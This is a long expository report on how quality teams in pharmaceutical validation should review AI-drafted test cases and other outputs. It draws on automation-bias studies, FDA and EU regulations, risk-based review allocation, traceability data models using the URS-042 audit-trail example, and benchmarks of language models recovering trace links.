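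Fluent writing also makes wrong outputs easier to approve. Well-ordered, easy-to-read text feels truer, an effect Henrichmann and O'Connell call cognitive ease. When people write validation documents, a muddled sentence often points to muddled thinking, so experienced reviewers learn to slow down there. AI drafts give them few such warnings. In *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr argues that this is why reviewers apply less scrutiny to complete, authoritative-looking output, not because they are careless.

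AI outputs can be much clearer than they are faithful. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), most models scored 4 to 5 for the clarity of their specifications but only 2 to 3 for fidelity. These were small, older models such as Llama 3 and Mistral. Newer ones are probably more faithful, but they also write at least as well. *Trusting the Tool* cites a related finding that people who received fluent AI help felt they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. A reviewer who has read a polished risk assessment may similarly believe they have assessed the risk.

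There is less evidence on fatigue. Henrichmann and O'Connell say that reviewing large volumes of similar, mostly correct output wears down even the most qualified reviewer, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible for a package in which 200 test cases begin with nearly the same login steps and one lacks a check near the end.

Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did, apparently because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Reading a test case differs from searching a picture, so the size of the effect in document review could be quite different.

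If it does apply there, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improved. Suppose a new model reduces the faulty test cases from ten in 200 to two, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70 to 50 percent. The reviewer now misses one error instead of three, so the company is still better off. But the company would be wrong to keep assuming that the reviewer catches 70 percent, especially if it had dropped another control because of that figure.

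### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an early study with specialists, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

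A more recent trial involved a language model and physicians trained to use one. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to critically evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

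Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 20). Both groups received good advice on the other three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the difference on the flawed cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how they would have done alone.

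*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) has the advantage that its pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before seeing an AI's estimate, after which they could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the revision moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold. The AI led them to correct a mistake in 29 of these cases and to abandon a correct answer in the other 38, about 7 percent of all assessments. That percentage understates the risk from a wrong AI estimate, because the total includes many assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

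None of these experiments tested validation staff, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, drew on literature, regulations and expert interviews but did not include an experiment on reviewers. Applying the experimental findings to validation is therefore an extrapolation.

The comparison with physicians is most convincing for recommendations in live systems. An analyst who classifies a deviation, like a physician with a written case, weighs incomplete facts and makes a judgement that others could dispute. The comparison is weaker for drafted test cases, because the reviewer can check each one against an approved requirement. But half of the recommendations in the physicians' flawed set were deliberately wrong, as were 30 percent of the suggestions in the mammography study. A validation reviewer who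 has seen 150 good drafts in a row has more reason to trust the next one, and could do worse than the doctors did.

### Where people with AI do better

AI advice often helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises systematic reviews and meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model outperformed, on average, clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The gains varied widely, and the reviews found substantial risks of bias in the studies. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with 50 physicians, found no significant improvement from access to a model, although the model scored higher on its own.

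The value of review depends on how much better the AI performs with a reviewer than alone. If an AI drafts better tests than the validation team used to write, the tests will improve even if nobody reads them, so that gain isn't due to the reviewer. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and others in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. On average, the doctors' judgement added little to what the AI provided in those cases. But they were making their own diagnoses, and a person whose only job is to find errors might add more.

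There is good evidence that review can remove errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors are easier to find than a missing check in a plausible test, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Still, the result shows that a poor detection rate is not inevitable.

Some of the evidence for automation bias may also exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Most of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own work, which included all four that found no bias. The survey suggests that much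 of the effect comes from people having no incentive to review properly.

This is the best argument against assuming that validation reviewers will do as badly as the volunteers in these experiments. Its strength depends on the reviewer's working conditions. A validation specialist has a professional stake in the result, but may also face a release deadline and have a manager who counts approved documents.

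### Can training solve the problem?

Henrichmann and O'Connell say that training alone will not solve the problem, because it comes from process design and working conditions. The trial by Qazi and colleagues supports them. The physicians had 20 hours of AI training, probably more than many validation reviewers will get, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to training or no training and give both groups the same faulty material.

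*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers an indirect comparison, in which members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 percent of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Training may explain part of the difference, but cadets differ from the general public in many other ways. Both groups also rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, so a course that only made validation reviewers more suspicious could lead them to send back good drafts along with bad ones.

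Training people to watch for their own bias has another difficulty. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate. A reviewer who has learned to be wary of the feeling that "this looks right" will also have that feeling about correct drafts, and most drafts are correct.

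What reviewers see can affect their performance even after training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, in which those who received cues about the accuracy of the LLM's recommendations scored higher.

Knowing the subject probably helps reviewers more than knowing about the biases. Someone who knows that users must not be able to edit an audit trail has a reason to look for that check in the draft for URS-042. Hubmayr believes that nobody at Purolea knew enough about good manufacturing practice to recognise the errors, and a course on automation bias would not have taught them that. But expertise alone is not enough. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study still graded more than half of the cases incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

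## How much review does each AI output need?

Since reviewers find fewer errors when they hurry or read too much similar material, a company has to decide which AI outputs they should spend time on. This depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how far a reviewer can check it against a source. The FDA's software assurance guidance offers a method for judging the harm.

### The FDA's risk method

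FDA asks companies to start by defining the intended use of each function, as well as of the software as a whole. A spreadsheet that only records temperatures from a curing process may need little more than a supplier assessment and correct installation. If a formula in the same spreadsheet calculates whether the process is performing properly, the company may also have to validate the formula.

Next, the company identifies reasonably foreseeable failures, including unlikely ones such as a power outage. A plausible but wrong answer from an AI tool clearly counts as reasonably foreseeable.

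The company then rates each function. A function poses a high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. All other functions are "not high", although a company may use finer grades such as moderate and low.

Finally, the company matches its assurance work to the rating. For a high-risk function, the effort should reflect the possible harm to a patient, and may include scripted tests with detailed records. Unscripted testing may be enough for other functions. Other controls, such as a later inspection of the product, can reduce the assurance work needed.

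This method rates software functions, but a company can also ask what could happen if a single AI output were wrong and nobody noticed. It must consider effects beyond the tool itself. In one of FDA's examples, a function that helps write test scripts gets a low rating because it runs in a separate test environment, where a failure would only delay updates. An AI that drafts tests can cause more harm. If its test for URS-042 passes a faulty audit trail, the fault enters the live laboratory system.

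FDA wrote the guidance for medical device makers. Novak (2026), in *What Is Computer Software Assurance, And What Are Its Benefits?*, notes that the device quality regulation behind the guidance does not apply to drug manufacturing. Spectroscopy's *CSA Much Ado About Nothing* points out that the earlier draft mentioned only device regulations.

Drug makers use the approach anyway, largely through GAMP 5. *Finding the Assurance in Computer Software Assurance* (Wakeham, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wyn, 2024) argues that a company can get all the benefits of the approach by applying GAMP 5. Louie Rayal, a vice president at GSK, describes one such use in *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems* (Rayal and O'Connell, 2026). AI produces short summaries in place of long narrative documents, while the risk assessments, test results, approvals and traceability remain.

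A binding US rule, eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, also requires drug makers to check computer input and output for accuracy, to a degree and at a frequency that depend on the system's complexity and reliability. Companies once petitioned FDA to drop routine checks for validated systems. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1987) explains that the agency refused because errors occurred even in validated systems and insufficient checking had led to several recalls. It adds that companies need not check all input and output. This supports varying the amount of review, but a 1987 policy does not settle whether someone must clear "any output" from an AI agent.

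A drug maker should consider its own use of a system before adopting the ratings in the device guidance. FDA rates the record-keeping functions of a training system as not high risk because a failure would damage records but not foreseeably compromise safety. In the tablet manufacturer's LIMS, an editable audit trail could lead to the release of a failing batch, so URS-042 remains high risk.

### What if the safeguard is a person?

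FDA illustrates the effect of human review with two versions of the same software feature. Both versions automatically order manufacturing materials and deliver them to production. If either fails, production could receive the wrong material.

In one version, a qualified person checks the materials before use. That person should reject a wrong delivery, so the mix-up should not compromise safety, and the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate, which counts as "not high". In the other, the software also checks the materials, without a person checking them first. The manufacturer rates this risk as high and chooses assurance work to match the possible harm to patients.

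The lower risk rating therefore depends on the person actually rejecting wrong materials. If the person signs without looking, the two versions are equally dangerous, so the lower rating is wrong, and the manufacturer has tested that version less.

The same thing can happen with the deviation classifier. Suppose the company rates it as not high risk, and so tests it lightly, because an analyst reviews every proposal. If the analyst accepts almost all of them, the company has neither a well-tested model nor an effective reviewer. Under draft Annex 22, a company could similarly test a model less when a person reviews its outputs, but it would be expected to monitor the reviewer's performance.

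The reasoning can also become circular if a company counts on review to lower an output's risk rating. The lower rating justifies a quicker review, which no longer catches the errors the company was relying on it to catch. To avoid this, the company can rate each output as though nobody would review it, and use that rating to decide how much review the output needs. When it relies on review to justify less testing of the AI, it should count only the errors that the reviewer has been shown to catch.

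### Which outputs can a reviewer check against a source?

Frank Henrichmann, the GAMP committee chair interviewed in Henrichmann and O'Connell, sorts AI outputs by what he calls certainty. By this he means how far someone can derive the output from source evidence and reproduce it independently, not how confident the AI sounds.

AI outputs range from reproducible work to conclusions. A person or a separate program can repeat completeness checks, reconciliations, searches for missing references, traceability statistics and the reformatting of approved content, then compare the results. Conclusions include judgements about whether test evidence is adequate, whether a deviation is significant or whether the system meets a requirement. Henrichmann is relaxed about the reproducible outputs but says that human effort must increase for the conclusions.

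A drafted test case falls somewhere in between. The reviewer can compare each step and expected result with URS-042, but has to judge whether the steps together are enough. Where it falls depends on what the company wants to know. Confirming that URS-042 has a test is a completeness check, but deciding whether the test is adequate takes judgement.

How much review an output needs depends on both its risk and its derivability. Anybody can reproduce a list of untested requirements, but an error in it could leave the audit trail untested. A poor choice of wording on a help page does little harm, even though the wording is a matter of judgement. The table below combines the two scales, with risk rated as though nobody reviewed the output. It is a suggestion, not a regulatory requirement.

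| Kind of output | High risk if wrong | Not high risk if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducible from a source** | *List of requirements without a test.* Repeat the whole check with a separate method. A person resolves every difference and examines some items reported as complete. | *Terminology check on a user manual.* Run an automatic check and have a person examine a sample. |
| **Draft based on a source, with some choices** | *Test case for URS-042.* Someone who knows the system compares every step and expected result with the requirement and its risks, then looks for what is missing. | *Test case for a menu colour.* Compare it briefly with the requirement. Review a sample in full. |
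| **Judgement** | *Severity of the warm refrigerator deviation.* A process expert examines the temperature log and stability data and reaches a reasoned conclusion. The quality unit approves it. | *Whether to fix a spelling mistake in a help page before release.* One qualified person decides and records a short reason. |

A script can sometimes check a high-risk output better than a person reading it slowly. For a list of 400 requirements, repeating the check with a separate script will probably find more errors than a tired person reading every row. Reviewers can spend the time saved on the severity ratings and the test for URS-042, where a script can do much less.

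Some people in the industry prefer a fixed list of decisions that always need a human signature, however confident the AI is. Rayal lists intended use, system classification, risk assessments, acceptance of remaining risk, the outcome of deviations, validation conclusions and production release. Most of these would fall in the high-risk judgement cell, so the two approaches lead to the same result in the most important cases.

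Rayal's list establishes who is accountable, which still matters even if an AI makes better decisions than the person signing. It does not establish how long that person should spend or what they should examine. Rayal's general criterion is also very broad, covering any decision that could affect patient safety, product quality, regulatory compliance or data integrity, which includes most decisions in a validation project. A company can sensibly use the list to assign responsibility and the table to plan the work behind each signature.

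### How should a team divide 40 hours?

The following illustrative calculation uses assumed detection rates. An AI drafts 400 test cases, of which 100 cover high-risk functions. The drafts contain 20 errors, eight of them in the high-risk tests. The team has 40 hours for review.

Suppose reviewers find half of the errors in both high-risk and other tests when they spend six minutes on every test. If they instead spend 18 minutes on each high-risk test and two on each of the others, suppose they find 85 percent of the errors in the high-risk tests and 25 percent of the rest.

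| | Six minutes for every test | Time divided by risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours on high-risk tests | 10 | 30 |
| Hours on other tests | 30 | 10 |
| High-risk errors that escape | 4 of 8 | 1.2 of 8 |
| Other errors that escape | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| All errors that escape | 10 | 10.2 |

(The fractions are averages over many such packages.) Dividing review time by risk means that far fewer of the escaped errors concern functions that could harm a patient or corrupt important data. The total number of escaped errors does not fall, so a company that counted only the total would see no benefit.

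The result depends heavily on how reviewers use the extra 12 minutes. If they only read the same page more slowly and find 60 percent of the high-risk errors, 3.2 of those errors go undetected and the total rises to 12.2. The extra time is more useful if they open the configuration specification, consider how the function could fail and check whether the test would reveal the failure.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that reviewers miss more when they have less time. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of people who screen cell samples for signs of cancer with help from an automated system. When screening time fell from 5 to 3.7 minutes per slide, the share of slides in which they found an abnormality fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent. These figures support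 giving high-risk tests enough time, but they do not show how much a reviewer gains by spending 18 minutes instead of six.

Time pressure affects experts too. Trueblood and colleagues had 37 students and 19 pathologists identify cancerous blood cells in images, with either five seconds or one second to answer. The pathologists tended to distinguish the cells better, but both groups decided on less evidence when under time pressure.

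### How much can one person review?

Henrichmann recommends limiting how much each person reviews but gives no number. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), a European data protection report, recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time. Cytology, the examination of cell samples, offers a more detailed precedent. Like reviewers of AI outputs, cytology screeners look through large amounts of mostly normal material for a few serious exceptions.

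The US cytology rule in the eCFR lets one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than an eight-hour workday. Examining 100 slides in eight hours allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. A supervisor sets a lower limit for a screener whose results call for one, and reassesses it at least every six months. The laboratory also records how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took.

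FDA has allowed higher limits for screeners who have help from a machine. It set maximums of 200 and 170 slides a day for two image-assisted systems, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A screener who reviews 200 slides in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each. New York's proposed standards in Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) include a limit of 80 previously unevaluated gynaecological slides a day for each screener.

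These numbers don't apply to test cases, which vary much more in length than slides do, but a validation team could set limits in the same way. It could give each reviewer a daily maximum based on the errors that person finds and misses, and record the hours. At 18 minutes per test, a reviewer can complete at most 26 high-risk tests in an eight-hour day without breaks. All 100 would take one person almost four such days, so a plan that allows a single afternoon for them provides only for nominal review.

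### Sampling and triggers for closer review

The cytology rule in eCFR also requires review of work that appears to need no further attention. A qualified person must re-examine at least 10 percent of the gynaecological cases that screeners judged negative. The sample must include randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. The laboratory must re-examine these cases before it reports their results.

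A validation team could sample low-risk outputs in the same way, choosing some at random, adding those with a known warning sign, and finishing the review before approving the package. The random sample shows how common errors are where nobody expected them. Reviewing outputs with warning signs finds more errors per hour, but cannot show how common errors are across the whole package.

Sampling removes few errors. Suppose the team fully reviews 30 of the example's 300 lower-risk tests. Even a perfect reviewer would find only 1.2 of the 12 errors on average, and would have about a 28 percent chance of finding none. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the package has no errors. Sampling suits outputs where the company can tolerate individual errors, and it can show when those errors are more common than the company assumed.

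Some outputs need closer review whatever their original rating. Henrichmann prefers risk-based triggers to reviewing everything in full, and wants limits built into the tool that determine when it must pass a case to a person. Draft Annex 22 suggests one such trigger for its permitted models, an "undecided" result when confidence is low. Since a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, a team using one should rely on facts that it can verify:

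- The tool did not have a necessary source, such as the approved risk assessment.
- The output concerns a site, product or kind of event that was missing from the tool's test data.
- The draft contains a limit or reference that nobody can find in the source documents.
- A sampled output from the same package contained a serious error.
- The pattern of results is unusual, such as a site with no high-risk deviations for several months.

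If the team finds a serious error in a sample, it should review all outputs that could share the error's cause. If the AI left the "reason" field out of one audit trail test, correcting that test alone may leave the same gap in 20 others.

Someone has to look at many outputs together to find unusual patterns. A trigger based on a single deviation would probably not have revealed the problem at the packaging site that Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online.

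### Can risk tiers become an excuse not to look?

A team with a deadline has a reason to rate more outputs as low risk. Rayal describes validation teams under pressure to deliver more with fewer people. A risk rating can make a cut in review look like a considered decision. Wakeham and colleagues warn against this misuse and say that critical thinking should strengthen the controls on a process, not provide shortcuts.

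Suppose that, in the 40-hour example, the team mistakenly puts some of the tests with serious errors in the low-risk group, which gets two minutes per test, while the size of each group stays the same. Each misplaced error raises the average number of serious errors that escape by 0.6. With four of the eight misplaced, 3.6 escape, slightly fewer than the four that escape when every test gets six minutes. With five misplaced, 4.2 escape and uniform review is better. If the team skips the low-risk group entirely, four misplaced errors are enough to make uniform review better.

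Risk tiers can still work when some ratings are wrong, but much less well if "low risk" means no review. The two-minute check also gives reviewers a chance to correct the rating. For example, a reviewer who opens a test rated low risk and sees that it concerns user permissions can move it to the high-risk group.

The AI that produces an output should not determine how closely people review it. If the company in Bhandari's case had reviewed only the deviations its tool rated high, nobody would have looked at the ones wrongly rated low. People should set the review tiers from an approved risk assessment, preferably before the AI drafts anything. If an AI helped write that assessment, it needs full review too, because an item wrongly rated low reduces the scrutiny of every test that follows. Any reviewer should be able to move an output to a higher tier, but moving one to a lower tier should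 require a written reason and the quality unit's agreement.

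## How should AI-drafted documents be linked to requirements, risks and tests?

A team needs to know which requirement and risk each test belongs to so that it can spend an hour on the test for URS-042 and two minutes on the one for the menu colour. Traceability provides this information through documented two-way links between each requirement and its risks, design, tests and results. An AI tool can propose hundreds of links in minutes, but a link between a requirement and a test doesn't show that the test could detect a failure.

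### The rules in the draft and the rules in force

Four clauses of the European Commission's draft Annex 11 deal with these links:

- Under clause 6.4, a company keeps its requirements up to date as the system changes, so that they still describe it completely and accurately.
- Clause 6.5 requires documented traceability between individual requirements, the design specifications beneath them and the corresponding test cases.
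- Clause 9.2 bases the extent of testing on a documented risk assessment of individual requirements.
- Under clause 9.5, every test case traces to a requirement or specification, for example through a traceability matrix, a table that lists each requirement beside its tests. Tests without such a link "do not meet the requirements to qualification and validation".

Clause 9.5 matters more when AI drafts the tests, because extra tests take almost no effort to produce. Suppose 30 of 200 drafted tests check things that no requirement mentions, such as whether the LIMS logs out an idle user. Those 30 would not count, even if they are sensible. For each one, the company can add the missing requirement or drop the test. It should not let the tool link each test to the requirement with the most similar wording, because that would appear to satisfy the clause but mislead everyone who later relies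 on the matrix.

Clause 4.4 of the European Commission's 2011 annex, which is still in force, says only that user requirements should be traceable throughout the life cycle. It doesn't mention a matrix or discount untraced tests, so inspectors cannot yet cite a rule on either. However, under clause 4.7, companies should already have evidence that their test methods and scenarios are appropriate, with particular attention to limits and error handling. A company that can link a test to a requirement but can't explain why the test suits it therefore already has a problem.

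The European Commission's *Regulation 2025/2091* (2025) now legally requires manufacturers of veterinary medicines to keep user requirements traceable and to demonstrate that their tests are suitable. The regulation replaces the "should" of the earlier guidance with "shall", as Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains.

### A data model for the links

Many companies keep the traceability matrix in a spreadsheet, where a cell might read "TC-118" beside "URS-042". The cell doesn't show who made the connection, why, or which versions of the two documents they read. A better arrangement is to store requirements, risks, specifications, tests and results as separate records with version numbers, and join them with links of a stated type.

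Three types of link cover most of a validation project. A test *verifies* a requirement. A requirement *mitigates* a risk; for example, URS-042 mitigates the risk that an analyst changes a failing result to a passing one unnoticed. A specification is *derived from* a requirement, and an AI-drafted test is derived from whatever documents the AI used. Each test result needs links to one version of the test and one version of the system, and a failed result also needs a link to its deviation.

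If a requirement makes several claims that could fail separately, each claim gets its own record. A simple requirement has just one.

The link itself is a record too. The AI-drafted test for URS-042 might arrive with this one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| From | Test TC-118, version 1 |
| Type | Verifies |
| To | URS-042, version 3 |
| Proposed by | AI drafting tool |
| Source passage | "records every change to a test result" |
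| Reason | The last step checks that an entry appears after a change. |
| Status | Proposed |
| Confirmed by | (empty) |

The AI tool can only create links with the status "proposed". A person changes the status to "confirmed" or "rejected", and the software records that person's name. Keeping the rejected links shows how often the tool is wrong and stops it from proposing the same link again.

The source passage saves the reviewer time. Here it includes only the first few words of URS-042, which suggests that the test does not cover the rest. Software can also check that the passage appears in the cited version, which catches invented quotations. The reason is also generated text, so a reviewer should check it against the test. Rayal, the GSK vice president, expects inspectors to want similar information for any AI-written rationale: the inputs used, how the AI reached its conclusion, and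 links to requirements, risks, tests and approvals (Rayal and O'Connell).

The "derived from" links help reviewers catch tests whose expected results were taken from the LIMS configuration, including any mistakes in it. If a test's only such link is to the configuration specification, the reviewer knows to compare the expected result with URS-042.

### Four checks that software can run

With the links in this form, ordinary software can run four useful checks without any AI:

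```
REQUIREMENTS WITHOUT TESTS
for each claim in an approved requirement:
    if no approved test has a confirmed "verifies" link to it:
        list the claim

TESTS WITHOUT REQUIREMENTS
for each test:
    if it has no confirmed "verifies" link
       to an approved claim or specification:
        list the test

HIGH-RISK CLAIMS WITHOUT A CHALLENGING TEST
for each claim with a high risk rating:
    if no confirmed "verifies" link to it has the mark "challenge":
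        list the claim

SUSPECT LINKS AFTER A CHANGE
when a record gets a new version:
    for each confirmed link that starts or ends at the record:
        change the link's status to "suspect"
```

All four checks ignore links that nobody has confirmed. Otherwise the AI could empty the list of untested requirements by proposing a link for each one.

The third check depends on reviewers judging whether each test challenges the claim, meaning that it tries to make the system fail. They mark this when they confirm the link. Trying to save a change without a reason is a challenge, but entering a valid result and seeing the LIMS accept it is not.

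A link becomes suspect when the item at either end has changed since someone last confirmed the link. Suppose the company revises URS-042 so that users must choose the reason from a fixed list. The affected links become suspect, and the claim about the reason returns to the list of untested claims. A reviewer then either confirms that the old test still works or has it rewritten. If the test is rewritten, its own links become suspect too, so the change spreads through the documents only as far as it has real effects.

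Henrichmann considers this kind of maintenance the biggest gain from AI in traceability. In Henrichmann and O'Connell, he describes agents that read the whole document set and find requirements without tests, inconsistent identifiers, and changed requirements whose dependent documents were not updated. People make these errors when they keep a matrix by hand for months. An agent is most useful where the documents have no structured links yet. Once the links exist, the simple algorithms above give the same answer every time.

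### Structural completeness and adequacy

A matrix is structurally complete when every requirement is linked to a test. The test is adequate if it would fail on a system that did not meet the requirement. Henrichmann makes the same distinction with the example of an agent that links an audit trail requirement to a test because the test contains the words "audit trail". Henrichmann calls the matrix "formally perfect but substantively empty" if the test checks only that the audit trail function exists.

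Reviewers can assess adequacy by imagining a system with a single fault. They take one claim, suppose that the LIMS violates it and works correctly otherwise, and go through the test step by step. If every actual result would still match the expected one, the test says nothing about that claim. (A team can also try this for real on a copy of the system with a deliberate fault.)

The draft annex covers the adequacy of tests as well as their links to requirements. Under clause 9.4, testing should provide evidence that the system meets its requirements, so a test that would pass whether or not the system met the requirement is inadequate. Under clause 9.6, testing should focus more on access privileges, audit trails, and boundary and negative cases, nearly all of which need testing for URS-042.

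### URS-042 in full

The requirement reads: "The system records every change to a test result with user, old and new value, time and reason, and no user can edit that record." TC-118, the AI's test, only confirms that an entry appears after an analyst changes a result. It passes, and the matrix shows this:

| Requirement | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| URS-042 | TC-118 | Passed | Covered |

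Coverage is 100 percent. But URS-042 makes seven claims that could each be false while the other six are true:

| Claim in URS-042 | Would TC-118 fail if the claim were false? |
|---|---|
| 1. Every change to a test result creates an entry. | Only if the LIMS missed an analyst's ordinary change |
| 2. The entry shows who made the change. | No |
| 3. The entry shows the old value. | No |
| 4. The entry shows the new value. | No |
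| 5. The entry shows the time. | No |
| 6. The entry shows the reason. | No |
| 7. No user can edit the entry. | No |

TC-118 tests part of one claim and none of the other six. A reviewer who asks only whether the test concerns URS-042 will correctly answer yes and approve it. The gap becomes obvious only when the reviewer checks the test against each claim.

Six tests would fill it. Tests B, C, E and F are negative tests, in which the tester tries something the system should prevent or withstand.

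| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One analyst changes a result from 98.2 to 99.1. A second analyst changes it to 97.9 and gives a different reason. | Two entries, each with the right user, values, time and reason. The old value in the second entry is 99.1. | 2–6 |
| B | An analyst changes a result and leaves the reason blank. | The LIMS refuses to save, and the result keeps its old value. | 6 |
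| C | An analyst sets the workstation's clock back a day and changes a result. | The entry shows the correct time. | 5 |
| D | The tester changes results by every other route in the specification, such as a bulk edit or a repeat import from an instrument. | One entry for each changed result. | 1 |
| E | An administrator tries to switch off the audit trail and then change a result. | No result changes without an entry. | 1 |
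| F | Using one account for each role, including administrator, the tester tries to edit an existing entry. | The LIMS refuses each time, and the entry matches a copy exported beforehand. | 7 |

Test A replaces TC-118. It uses two analysts and two changes because a single change, or changes by only one analyst, would not reveal some faults. A LIMS might always record the result's first value as the "old value", which would be correct for the first change but could be wrong for the second. It might also record the name of the person who first entered the result instead of the person who changed it, which would go unnoticed if the same analyst did both. In tests B and F, the tester checks the stored data as well as the refusal because software can display an error message and still save the change.

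Even these tests don't prove the whole requirement. "Every change" and "no user" are universal claims, but a tester can only try the routes and roles that somebody has listed. Test D will therefore miss any route that is missing from the specification it uses. URS-042 also doesn't define whether a database administrator who can bypass the LIMS counts as a user. Somebody has to decide this, and an AI that splits the requirement into claims may well do so without mentioning it.

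URS-042 also doesn't mention deleting a result. Under section 9 of the 2011 annex, the reason for a change or deletion should be documented. Links between URS-042 and its tests wouldn't reveal this omission, because the tests can match the requirement perfectly without covering deletion. A "derived from" link from URS-042 to section 9 gives the reviewer a reason to compare the two.

A link to a regulation cannot replace the requirement itself. *The Problem with High-Level Regulatory User Requirements*, a post on a quality blog, criticises companies that write only that a system shall comply with Annex 11 or with Part 11, FDA's rule on electronic records. Such a statement refers to a collection of provisions, some of which may not apply, and gives a tester nothing specific to check.

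### How well do language models find links?

Researchers call the task of finding links between documents trace-link recovery. To test a model, they hide the known links between two sets of documents, have the model propose links, and compare its proposals with the originals. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the model finds.

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested models from 2024 on four sets of links. The set closest to validation links use cases to test cases in EasyClinic, a healthcare system. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) linked high-level requirements to more detailed ones in six public datasets and in Japanese documents from an industrial project, where many requirements are images.

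| Links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use cases to test cases (EasyClinic) | 58% | 93% |
| Use cases to interaction diagrams (EasyClinic) | 89% | 80% |
| Requirements to design (CM1, aerospace) | 40% | 82% |
| Requirements to regulations (CCHIT, healthcare) | 41% | 84% |
| High-level to detailed requirements (six public datasets combined) | 41% | 36% |
| High-level to detailed requirements (industrial project) | 34% | 29% |

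In the industrial project, the tool found 49 of 171 links. An earlier method that read only text found 17, because 110 of the links involved at least one image. Validation documents also contain screenshots, process maps and scanned tables, so a tool that ignores images could miss many links in them too.

Many of the missed links never reached the language model. To save time, the tool first searches for the documents most similar to each requirement and passes only those to the model. In Huang and colleagues' tuning set, this search retrieved only 49 percent of the true links, so a better model could not have recovered the rest.

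The search can also cap recall. On CCHIT, one of the six public datasets, the tool considered four candidates for each of 116 requirements, or 464 pairs. The dataset has 587 true links, so recall could not exceed 79 percent, and it reached 15 percent. Alturayeif and colleagues report 84 percent on CCHIT with a different set-up, which included a few labelled examples in the model's instructions. A supplier's recall figure therefore means little unless the supplier also explains how the tool chooses the pairs to compare.

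Small changes in the wording of a tool's instructions can also affect its results. When Alturayeif and colleagues asked whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement, the smallest Llama model rejected almost every pair. Its score on a measure that favours recall rose from 0.07 to 0.40 with instructions that were written for that model and omitted the word. A company should therefore put the tool's instructions under change control along with the model version.

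Checking existing links is a different task, with mixed results. In *TVR* (2025), which used automotive requirements, models without examples were poor at recognising invalid links. One called nearly every link invalid, although only about 10 percent were. *ReqToCode* (2026) reports that the full TVR method, which retrieves related material before the model answers, reached 98.87 percent accuracy on industrial data. That is impressive, but if the share of invalid links was the same, a program that accepted every link would have scored about 90 percent. If all of the method's errors were also invalid links that it accepted, it missed about 12 percent of the invalid links.

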